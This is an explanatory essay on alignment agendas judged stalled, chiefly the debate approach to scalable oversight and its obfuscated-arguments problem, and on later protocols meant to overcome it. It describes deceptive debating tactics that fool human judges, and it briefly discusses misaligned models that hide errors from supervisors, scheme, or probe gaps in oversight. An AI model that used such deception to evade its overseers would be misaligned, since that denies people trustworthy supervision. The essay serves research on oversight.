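# When alignment researchers judged their own agendas stalled or failed, and what evidence moved them

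## What does it mean to judge a research agenda stalled or failed?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The field has produced competing approaches since the 2010s, and in several prominent cases the people who built or championed an approach later declared it stuck, limited or not worth continuing. This happened to debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, and to eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to get a model to report what it knows even where people cannot check. It also happened to impact measures, which penalise a system for changing the world more than its task requires; to the research directions of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations; and to the hope of explaining neural networks in full.

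A researcher who reports that a method failed may have found a flaw in one design or concluded that the whole idea is hopeless. Some researchers stop working on an agenda only because they prefer other work.

### The alignment problem

Developers build a modern AI system by training a neural network on large amounts of data and then adjusting it by rewarding the outputs they like, rather than by programming its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet tell from inspecting the finished network what it will aim at in a new situation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, defines misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Its example is a model that confidently gives answers that stand up to human scrutiny but that it knows are wrong.

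Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to adjust a model. People rate the model's outputs, and training pushes it towards whatever they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Suppose a model writes a long program for a client who cannot read code. The client can see that the program runs and that the screen looks right, and will approve it even if it contains a security hole. Training on that approval will favour programs that look right, whether or not they are. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, described the general problem with two curves in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. The difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises as AI improves, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. He expected human feedback to start failing around where the curves cross. Shah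 and colleagues add that evaluation gets harder as the gap in ability between the system and its human raters widens, especially when the system works at machine speed and scale.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work too complex for people to judge directly. Most of these methods use AI to help judge the work. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human attention. By 2022 the concern had shifted from supervisors' time to their ability. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.

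Practice is ahead of research on using AI to oversee AI. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, so the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading company using one of the field's scalable oversight protocols in production.

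Researchers disagree about how much of the alignment problem remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported that in early 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. In the same article, Leike said the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Anthropic still treated the problem as open. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to strengthen alignment.

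### Agendas, proposals and verdicts

A research agenda is a connected line of work that pursues one idea for making AI safe. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research's annual survey of the field, sorts the year's work into about 70 agendas, though Arb Research admits that the boundaries are messy. An agenda may span many papers and organisations, and may be united by a shared method, a shared aim or just certain people working together.

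A proposal is far more specific than an agenda. It describes a training procedure or tool in enough detail that someone can look for cases where it fails. Within the debate agenda, for example, a proposal is a particular set of rules for who speaks when and what the judge can see. Researchers routinely replace a proposal with a better one within the same agenda, so an abandoned proposal can be a sign of ordinary progress.

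Arb Research also keeps a "Graveyard" of work known to be inactive, which had two entries in 2025. Inactivity is weak evidence of anything, since a team can fall silent because it failed, because it finished or because the money ran out. A verdict, meaning a stated judgement by researchers about an agenda's prospects, carries more information. Such verdicts come in five kinds:

- Refuted: a counterexample defeats the proposal. A plan to catch lies by asking a model every question twice collapses once somebody points out that the model can repeat the lie.
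- Bounded: the method works, but only for a limited class of cases. A checking procedure might be reliable for arithmetic, where people can inspect each step, and useless for long-range forecasts.
- Stalled: work continues without useful results. A group might publish a better honesty test every year while the models that developers train with those tests go on lying as often as before.
- Overtaken: AI developed differently from what the agenda assumed. The founder of AISafety.com, a startup that hoped to contribute to alignment, blamed its failure in *Retrospective* partly on the rapid advance of large language models.
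- Deprioritised: the work may succeed, but other work pays better. A Google DeepMind team put this verdict into the title of a 2025 report with the words "Deprioritising SAE Research", where an SAE, or sparse autoencoder, is a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features.

The kinds can overlap. The DeepMind title opens with "Negative Results", which signals a disappointment as well as a change of priorities. An agenda can also be overtaken without containing any mistake. According to Transformer, prominent researchers were debating in 2019 whether AI could ever come to understand human values, at a time when the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated environments. Developers then turned to training on vast quantities of human text, from which models picked up a good deal about human values. A researcher who had spent those years teaching values to game-playing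 systems could have done everything right and still found that most of the work was no longer relevant.

"Stalled" is probably the hardest verdict to establish, because slow work and stalled work look much the same from outside. Philosophers of science have proposed criteria for telling them apart.

### Three claims that people run together

"This proposal fails" is a claim about one design, while "this approach cannot work" covers every possible design based on the same idea, including those nobody has thought of yet. "I am stopping" only describes the speaker's own plans.

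A proposal can fail even if the broader approach behind it could still work. Suppose a team wants one AI system to check the code that another writes. It first proposes a checker that reads each file separately and flags anything dangerous. In an afternoon, a colleague finds a counterexample in which the coding system splits a malicious routine across two files, each harmless alone. More training can't fix this proposal, because the checker never reads the two files together. But the team could give the checker the whole program, or let it run the program in a sealed environment and observe the results. To show that the approach can't work, the colleague would need an argument that covers every possible checker, such as a proof that a coding system can always hide a flaw from any checker weaker than itself.

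A run of failures is still some evidence. If five proposals fail for unrelated reasons, a sixth may work, but if all five fail for the same reason, that reason is a candidate for the general argument. Such a reason can emerge from the builder-breaker method, in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other describes a plausible case where it fails.

Stopping work on an agenda does not imply that it has stalled or failed. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he left his AI safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, since he thinks current strategies will be enough. People also leave problems because they are hard. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, argues that selection effects favour researchers who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things to do. If so, a steady trickle of departures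 from a difficult agenda is poor evidence that the agenda was bad.

### How much one counterexample proves

Under the worst-case standard, a method must work in every plausible situation, so a single plausible counterexample defeats it. A situation is plausible if it remains coherent when someone fills in the details and does not contradict anything known about how AI systems learn. It does not have to be likely or to have been observed, so a researcher can reject a method because of a model that nobody has built.

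There are decent reasons for worst-case thinking, even though it sounds extreme. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a 2021 essay, compares it with cryptography. The inventors of public-key encryption assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They knew that most messages have no eavesdropper, but a scheme that is secure under that assumption is also secure under all the milder ones. A capable misaligned model would also search for gaps in its supervision, so developers who close nine gaps out of ten have gained very little. Finally, a researcher can often think up a failure in less time than it takes to run an experiment, and so can discard weak ideas quickly.

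The essay also warns that worst-case thinking can lead researchers to treat the training process as an adversary. A misaligned model may work against its developers, but the training process does not. If a few of the models that training could produce are dangerous, the risk depends on how common they are. If half of the possible models were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one. Showing that training could produce a dangerous model is therefore enough to defeat a method under the worst-case standard, but it provides almost no evidence about how likely that outcome is.

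Many researchers reject the standard for practical purposes and think a method need only work on the systems people actually build. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and they doubt that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees will be ready in time. They also assume that general capabilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that holds, a method only has to cope with the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and researchers can test it and fix its flaws before the next increase. Garriga-Alonso similarly argues that alignment is easier than expected because researchers can fail at it many times and still be OK.

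Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a related position that the field has increasingly adopted, which is that every technique fails under some conditions, so developers should combine several that cover for one another. A counterexample to one technique then shows a gap that another should cover. This strategy is vulnerable if the techniques tend to fail together. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, one in a thousand gets past all three when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same actions.

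The disagreement is over whether people will keep noticing flaws in future systems in time to fix them. Trial and error works only if supervisors notice the errors, and a system that can deceive them can hide those errors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are very superhuman. Success on today's models cannot settle the disagreement, and neither can a counterexample about a hypothetical future model unless there is some reason to think developers will build it.

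The kind of verdict therefore depends partly on the standard used to judge the agenda. The same counterexample can refute a proposal that was meant to be safe in every plausible situation, but only show the limits of one that was meant to help with the next generation of models. For example, a hypothetical model that schemes from the start is weak evidence against an agenda if its researchers never claimed it would handle scheming models. Arb Research labels many agendas by how difficult a world they are meant for, from optimistic to worst-case.

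### Why an author's own verdict counts, and how it can be wrong

People who built an agenda know things about it that outsiders do not, including the variants they tried and never published, but they also have reasons to keep quiet about its failure. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, a 2021 study of researchers who had stopped believing their own results, included an anonymous survey of 316 scientists, many of them psychologists. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but the loss of confidence was public in only 17% of the cases they described. Among those who had not gone public, 68% did not feel sure enough, 33% worried about hurting their coauthors' feelings and 24% worried about how the admission would look.

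The sample was not representative, and doubting one finding is a smaller step than giving up an agenda. But if alignment researchers behave at all similarly, most of their doubts stay private, and the ones they publish tend to be those they hold with some confidence.

Admitting failure may harm researchers' credibility less than they fear, at least with the general public. *No harm in being self-corrective* reports an experiment in which researchers who expressed self-criticism lost no credibility with participants, while those who presented their findings as fixed and definite lost some. But the public does not award grants or jobs, and a researcher who abandons an agenda also gives up years of specialised work.

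Authors can still be wrong about their own agendas. Someone who has spent years on one version of an idea can mistake the limits of that version for the limits of the idea. The evidence is also often less decisive than it would be for a single finding. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann, one pair of authors in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, had reported in 2013 that Germans with noble-sounding surnames such as Kaiser were more likely to be managers. Uri Simonsohn then reanalysed an expanded version of their data with a better control for how common each name was. The effect vanished, and Silberzahn and Uhlmann helped publish the correction. An alignment agenda has no single dataset to reanalyse, so its builders have to forecast whether work that nobody has done yet would succeed.

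A judgment that an agenda has stalled can go out of date. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes researchers who study the inner workings of networks losing hope in their favoured technique around 2024–2025, and the field starting to feel exciting again by September 2026 with a wider set of tools. The pace of research is changing as well. A team that called its agenda stalled in 2021 was judging by how many ideas a handful of people could try in a year. In 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI systems propose their own training methods and data, and the best of these significantly reduced all ten kinds of alignment failure they studied, including deception. Public benchmarks could already measure those failures, so the experiment leaves open whether automated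 researchers can make progress on problems where nobody knows how to check the answer.

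## Why did the researchers testing debate conclude that it could not verify long arguments?

Debate was one of the first proposals for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, suggested having a second AI system point out the flaws that a human judge would miss. By the end of 2020, Paul Christiano and his colleague Beth Barnes had watched people debate under many sets of rules and concluded that debate stops working once an argument is too long for the debaters to search for flaws.

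### How the 2018 proposal works

A debate starts with a question, such as where to go on vacation. Two copies of a model each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Only one copy can win, and training rewards each for winning, much as game-playing systems improve by playing against themselves. Because people's time is expensive, a separate model can learn to imitate the judge and decide most debates. After training, the model can skip the debate and give only its opening answer, which by then should be one it could defend.

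Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical question. If the claim is true, a model trained only to win does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can.

In their vacation example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. They never discuss the beaches or the weather in February, and if Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses. A full case for any destination would branch into dozens of considerations, but a debate follows only one branch. If a capable opponent attacks the weakest point of an argument and the point holds,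 the judge has some reason to trust the parts that nobody discussed.

The 2018 paper included one small experiment. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a neural network that saw nothing else of the image. Given six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the programs chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to commit to a digit at the outset, and 74.4% if it could change its answer. The result was encouraging, but the dishonest program could not fake a pixel, and a debate of six moves is a poor test of long arguments.

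### What the mathematics promised

Irving and colleagues also worked out how much a judge could learn from a debate in principle. They replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Alone, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. It can answer harder ones if given a solution to check, just as people can check a completed sudoku that they could not have solved. A debate adds an objection to the solution, a reply to the objection, and so on. With enough rounds and perfect play on both sides, a suitable polynomial-time judge gets the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

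Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^50 (about a quadrillion). Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and Bob again picks the half with the wrong count. After 50 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

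In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues extended the result to a larger class of problems. Ordinary debate can fail when the disputed object is too big to describe to the judge, because a liar can describe it vaguely and fill in the details later to suit each challenge. They addressed this with cross-examination, in which the developers save a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't tailor its answers to the challenge. A liar therefore has to describe the same object every time or contradict itself, and the opponent can show the contradiction to the judge. With this rule, perfect play gives the right answer to any problem in NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long but which a computer could check step by step.

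Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob can pick out the false half only if he can count the primes in each half himself. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies and did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, an essay from July 2020, ranked safety proposals by the hardest class of problems they could solve with optimal models. One commenter objected that no physical machine could play these perfect strategies, so arguments about them do not establish that a real system would be safe. Another replied that it is still useful to know what happens at the optimum, even if no system reaches it.

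Barnes and Christiano expected real models to have limited computing power, but hoped they would have internal shortcuts for problems that would take exponentially many steps to explain to a person. In a debate, a model could then explain just the part of the shortcut that its opponent challenged.

### The physics debates

The experiments began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people playing the debaters. Irving and Long Ouyang were also on the team. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding more than calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level will go down, stay the same or rise when the ice melts.

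One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Both knew more physics than the judge, and this gap represented the one between a very capable model and its supervisors. The team later screened the crowd workers it hired as judges, selecting for attentive people who did not know physics. To qualify, a worker had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

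Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set this target because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, not just a measurable improvement over a judge working alone. The early debates, in which people typed whatever they liked, fell short even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team then looked for the tactic that was letting the dishonest side win, changed the rules to stop it and ran more debates.

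The first problem was that dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, claimed not to understand them or kept returning to their best points. When an honest debater asked what would happen if the ice froze unevenly, the opponent stalled by asking what that meant and then raised a new question. The team responded by requiring each side to break its case into a few explicit claims and object to specific claims made by the other. The next round covered only one of those disputes, and whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate.

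Debaters then found that they could mislead without saying anything false. If every claim in a round was true but the claims together suggested a wrong conclusion, the honest side had no false claim to attack. The team therefore let debaters choose, in every round, to argue about which answer the claims really supported.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In one debate the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill over. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The debater used whichever meaning was being challenged less. The team again used cross-examination as the remedy. They couldn't save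 a copy of a human debater, so they tried to get the same effect in other ways, such as returning to the original statement and replaying the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent.

The last of these problems was looping. When the researchers chose at random which side would pick the next dispute, a dishonest debater could keep raising the same question, so the debate never reached a point simple enough to judge. The researchers then began deducting a small part of a debater's score in exchange for the right to choose. Barnes explained the reasoning to Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can lose points several times and win them back by exposing it, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find.

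With these rules in place, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised in August 2020 for people who knew physics and were "very good at argumentation and deception". Their job was to beat trained honest debaters before judges who had five minutes to assess the final round. But the payment rule has the same weakness as the prime-counting game, because it helps the honest debater only if that debater knows where the mistake is.

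### The failure they could not fix

Barnes had already run into a case where the honest side could not find the flaw in a dishonest argument. She was arguing both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the jets reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one jet goes farther. Back on the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where. A judge might still have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but would have been weighing one whole argument against another. Barnes and colleagues thought this was less likely to work in fields that judges do not understand.

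In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described the general problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a conclusion that both debaters know to be false, and it has these properties:

- A small number of faulty steps, perhaps only one, is enough to make it invalid.
- It is too long for anyone to have much chance of finding a faulty step by naive search.
- Neither debater knows where the faulty steps are.

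The problem also depends on there being an honest argument that looks similar. Honest arguments can be long too, and a single error can invalidate them, so a dishonest debater can always say there must be a mistake somewhere. The honest debater will struggle to answer this if the judge has no reason to believe the opponent would have found such a mistake if it existed.

A dishonest debater builds an obfuscated argument by picking a sub-claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the false answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer. If the opponent challenges either part, the debater defends it with another sub-claim chosen the same way.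 After many rounds, the debater is either defending something that happens to be true or has collected so many useful falsehoods that the false answer is easy to support.

Barnes and Christiano also gave a version in formal logic, where the trick is easier to see. Let F be the false conclusion and A some statement with an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. An honest debater who does not know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The dishonest debater then supports each claim with two more, built in the same way on new statements, giving four claims of which exactly one is false.

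Each further round doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one, and a judge who checks 100 has a chance of just under 10%. After 20 rounds there are more than a million claims, and 100 checks would find the false one in about one debate in 10,000. An honest debater who knew where the error was could lead the judge to it in 20 steps, but one who had to guess at each step would reach it in about one debate in a million.

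Some long arguments are less fragile. If a conclusion could be false only when at least a tenth of the steps behind it were wrong, checking 30 steps at random would expose a false conclusion about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought judges could still trust arguments that were short or robust in this sense.

The prime-counting game fails in much the same way when the players can count exactly only over small ranges and must estimate the rest. Suppose Alice claims 1,000 primes too many and uses fairly accurate estimates to spread the excess over both halves of the range. Bob has to guess which half to challenge, and each guess removes about half of the remaining excess from the dispute. After ten guesses, the disputed range contains only about one excess prime. After another ten or twenty, Alice's count for the remaining range is probably correct, and Bob loses.

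Barnes and Christiano said they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying and could find no feature that reliably identified them. They could not ban arguments that differ from the debater's real reasons, because an honest expert who relied on intuition also has to construct a different argument for a layperson. They could not ban long arguments either, because one honest argument had already reached around 30 statements with less than half of it written out. At the ends of its branches, the two debaters sometimes disagreed by only about one percentage point, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a statement to side with the honest debater.

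### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, which are extremely hard to recover from it. Barnes and Christiano imagined a debate on whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater reports that a standard test shows that the number is composite, then proves in two steps that the test is reliable. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies that the test never wrongly calls a number composite.

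The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than some number X and none larger than X, choosing X so that the two claims look equally likely. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which, because anyone who could always tell would be able to find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range, and neither debater can do that. The honest debater can therefore say only that the argument contains a mistake somewhere.

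The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable. Breaking the arguments into smaller steps doesn't help, because one debater still ends up saying that a step is correct, and the other that it is probably correct but might not be. The judge can tell the two cases apart only by checking enough of the honest proof to be confident that it contains no error. A judge with the resources to do that wouldn't need a debate, because both sides could write out their full proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them.

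Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. An honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a proof about primality testing is much easier than factoring a huge number. If the opponent can't find a mistake, the proof is probably correct, but failing to find a factor is no sign that the number is prime. Judges could learn to reject arguments of this sort. The physics arguments worried them more because the honest and dishonest versions looked alike. They also pointed out that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

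One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but the debater's reasons for suspecting obfuscation might be hard to defend. A physicist may feel from experience that one approach to a problem will get messy and another won't, and debate is bad at checking that kind of knowledge.

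### What they concluded

In December 2020, the researchers concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, these are the conclusions in the complexity class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin writes out a complete proof, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, sometimes tossing coins to decide what to look at. Debate can still handle an argument short enough for the debaters to write down in full, but it can no longer verify an exponentially large argument by following a single path through it, which was the main attraction of the 2018 results.

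Barnes and Christiano called the problem a possible "important quantitative limitation". They thought debate might still let people verify arguments they could not follow unaided, but that these arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used to train the model. They also believed that many important decisions can't be justified by any argument that is short or robust enough. In their view, experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in any reasonable time, write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

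Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that has learned from thousands of physics problems that one method tends to work better than another. An opponent could challenge this by asking how the method did on each half of the training data, and then on smaller and smaller portions. No efficient model would store those details, so the debater could not defend something it had correctly learned.

Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with noticing years earlier that the best strategy in a debate may be too hard to compute. They added that dishonest people debating in ordinary language can often create this situation deliberately, in a way that seems hard to distinguish from honest play. That makes the weakness much more serious. If it arose only for questions about factoring and the like, developers could avoid using debate for those questions, but a general tactic can turn up in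 a debate on any subject.

The evidence for such a tactic was suggestive at best. Barnes told Filan that the group had not robustly shown by experiment that people could use it. They had come up with some of the arguments, looked them over and thought that someone could become good at producing them with practice. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. She was pessimistic herself but did not think that other people should necessarily be convinced. The experiments do show that the people who designed the rules, and who wanted them to work, could not stop the tactic, but they do not show how often a trained model would discover it. More capable models would not obviously solve the problem, because the debaters are copies of the same model and would get better at hiding flaws as well as finding them.

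### Why iterated amplification has the same weakness

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to better understand iterated amplification, an earlier proposal of Christiano's. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones. For the vacation question, these might be what flights cost, which climates the traveller likes and whether the passport is valid. The current model answers the easier questions, the person combines its answers into an overall answer, and the developers train a new model to produce that overall answer directly. They then repeat the process with the new model. After enough rounds, the model should be able to answer questions as well as a vast tree of people who each handle one small piece.

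Debate and amplification have much in common. The complexity class PSPACE can be defined through long games between opponents or through questions that break down into sub-questions many layers deep. Irving and colleagues showed that debate corresponds to the first definition and amplification to the second. Both methods also need a way to rely on an enormous tree of reasoning that nobody examines in full.

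In amplification, the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a breakdown that includes sub-questions the model can't answer. Suppose someone splits the question about RSA-2048 into a thousand smaller ones about whether there is a prime factor in a certain range. The model doesn't know, but "probably not" is a good guess for almost every range. Together, these guesses suggest that the number has no factors at all. The general point, made in the replies under Barnes and Christiano's post, is that people can't always tell such a breakdown from a sound one without unpacking the whole thing.

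The case against amplification had less support than the case against debate. The physics experiments did not test amplification, and the written argument against it was a few lines and a promise of a longer post, which a reader later looked for and could not find. In a comment on *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, Christiano still called amplification a plausible way to train superhuman systems, though he said the usable size of its trees has limits that basically mirror those on debate.

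### Two ways round the limit

Barnes and Christiano thought that theory or experiments with machine learning would now be more useful than further debates between people. They thought one way forward was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate the flaws. Researchers have since worked on new rules for debate, including the doubly-efficient and prover-estimator protocols listed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

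The other was to find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data, so that the model need not defend each piece of that knowledge in a debate. Barnes described one version to Filan, called imitative generalisation. Suppose a model has to label pictures of dog breeds, and every husky in its training data is standing in snow. It may learn that snow means husky. To avoid this, the developers search for written instructions that help people label the training pictures correctly and that those people find reasonable in advance. Someone who knows roughly what dogs are would prefer "grey, fluffy and a bit like a wolf" to "has snow in the background". Barnes said the group had no version that looked as if it would work, because nobody knew how to write down everything a large network has learned in a form people could read.

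By the time of that interview in April 2021, she had stopped working on debate and Christiano was setting up a new research organisation. Part of the group later worked on eliciting latent knowledge.

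## Has the obfuscated-arguments problem been overcome since?

Theorists have solved about half of the problem. Under debate rules they have devised since 2025, a dishonest debater gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw where neither side can find it. But an honest debater still can't win with a long argument that a single error would ruin. The main debate experiments of 2026 tested neither result, because their debates were too short and simple for the problem to arise.

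### Writing the whole argument out

Irving kept working on debate after the 2020 verdict. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), he, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras dropped the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In their protocol, the honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the human judge answers a fixed number of questions however long the problem is.

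Suppose someone wants a review of the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and writes instructions that include judgement calls, such as whether a study has clear methodological flaws. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, predicting what a human expert would say at each judgement call. Bob reads the record and points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the review takes T steps, the honest side needs on the order of T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The researchers extended the result to judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question, and they checked the main theorem of that extension with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

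Obfuscated arguments do no harm here, because Alice has to write every step in a form that a person could judge, and Bob can go through the steps until he finds a bad one. But the protocol covers only arguments the debaters can write out in full, which Barnes and Christiano had already said debate could handle. It saves the judge a great deal of time but doesn't widen the range of conclusions the judge can trust. For example, a model might use shortcuts learned in training to reach an answer whose human-readable justification is as long as the training data, and nobody could write out a justification that long.

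To reach such answers, the debaters would again have to explore a single path through a huge argument, which brings back obfuscation. The researchers first looked for a way for Bob to expose a bluff. Suppose Alice claims to know which ranges contain a factor of some enormous number. Bob can multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice the same question about the product. Because he knows the answer, he can show that she can't do what she claims. But this requires solved problems that look just like the disputed one, and for some problems in cryptography, producing a solved example is as hard as solving the original. The researchers could not make the idea work in general.

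### Letting Bob admit that he does not know

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. They released the first version in June 2025 and a corrected one in July 2026. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator, and a debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob says how likely he thinks it is that the correct answer is yes.
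2. Alice breaks the claim under discussion into a few subclaims. She also says whether Bob's last estimate was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The scoring rule compares what those probabilities imply about the larger claim with Bob's last estimate of it. Alice gains the difference if she called its direction correctly and loses it if she got it wrong. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.
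5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it. At the bottom, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

To see why a liar gains so little, suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, the 617-digit product of two primes from the 2020 debate example, is prime. She splits the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules Bob had to name the false claim, and would have been wrong nine times out of ten. Now he can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Assume for simplicity that a judge could then settle whichever claim Alice picks. If she bets that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time, so she averages zero. Betting that it is too high also averages zero.

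In general, Bob needs estimates that Alice can't beat on average with any bet available to her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can produce such estimates with only moderately more computing power than Alice uses. In their proof, they start with uniform guesses for Bob, find a bet that Alice could win, adjust the guesses to remove her profit, and repeat until no such bet is left. They show that the number of adjustments is limited.

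Nobody can run that procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. Training would have to reach a similar strategy another way, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will. The bound on the computation Bob needs also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per step. Going from three to ten multiplies the bound by about seven million, so Alice can offer only a handful at a time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight, whereas early theory assumed an AI system that could already solve the problem.

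### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

A debate protocol is sound if a dishonest debater with a false claim cannot win, and complete if an honest debater with a true claim can. The betting argument establishes soundness. Completeness is harder to establish because Bob may be the one lying.

Suppose Alice has a correct argument of 100 steps, all of them necessary. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong but that he doesn't know which. He then gives each step a 99% chance of being right and the conclusion no chance. These probabilities are consistent, and his estimate for each step is only one percentage point too low. Alice therefore earns very little by correcting any one estimate, and Bob can deny a true conclusion with little penalty.

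An honest Bob should say exactly the same about an obfuscated 100-step argument with one hidden flaw. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not flip when its subclaims are slightly wrong. They measure stability with a number, ρ (rho). If each subclaim's probability is off by at most one percentage point, the conclusion's can be off by at most ρ points. The 100-step argument has a ρ of 100, while an argument that rests on a comfortable majority of studies can have a ρ of 4.

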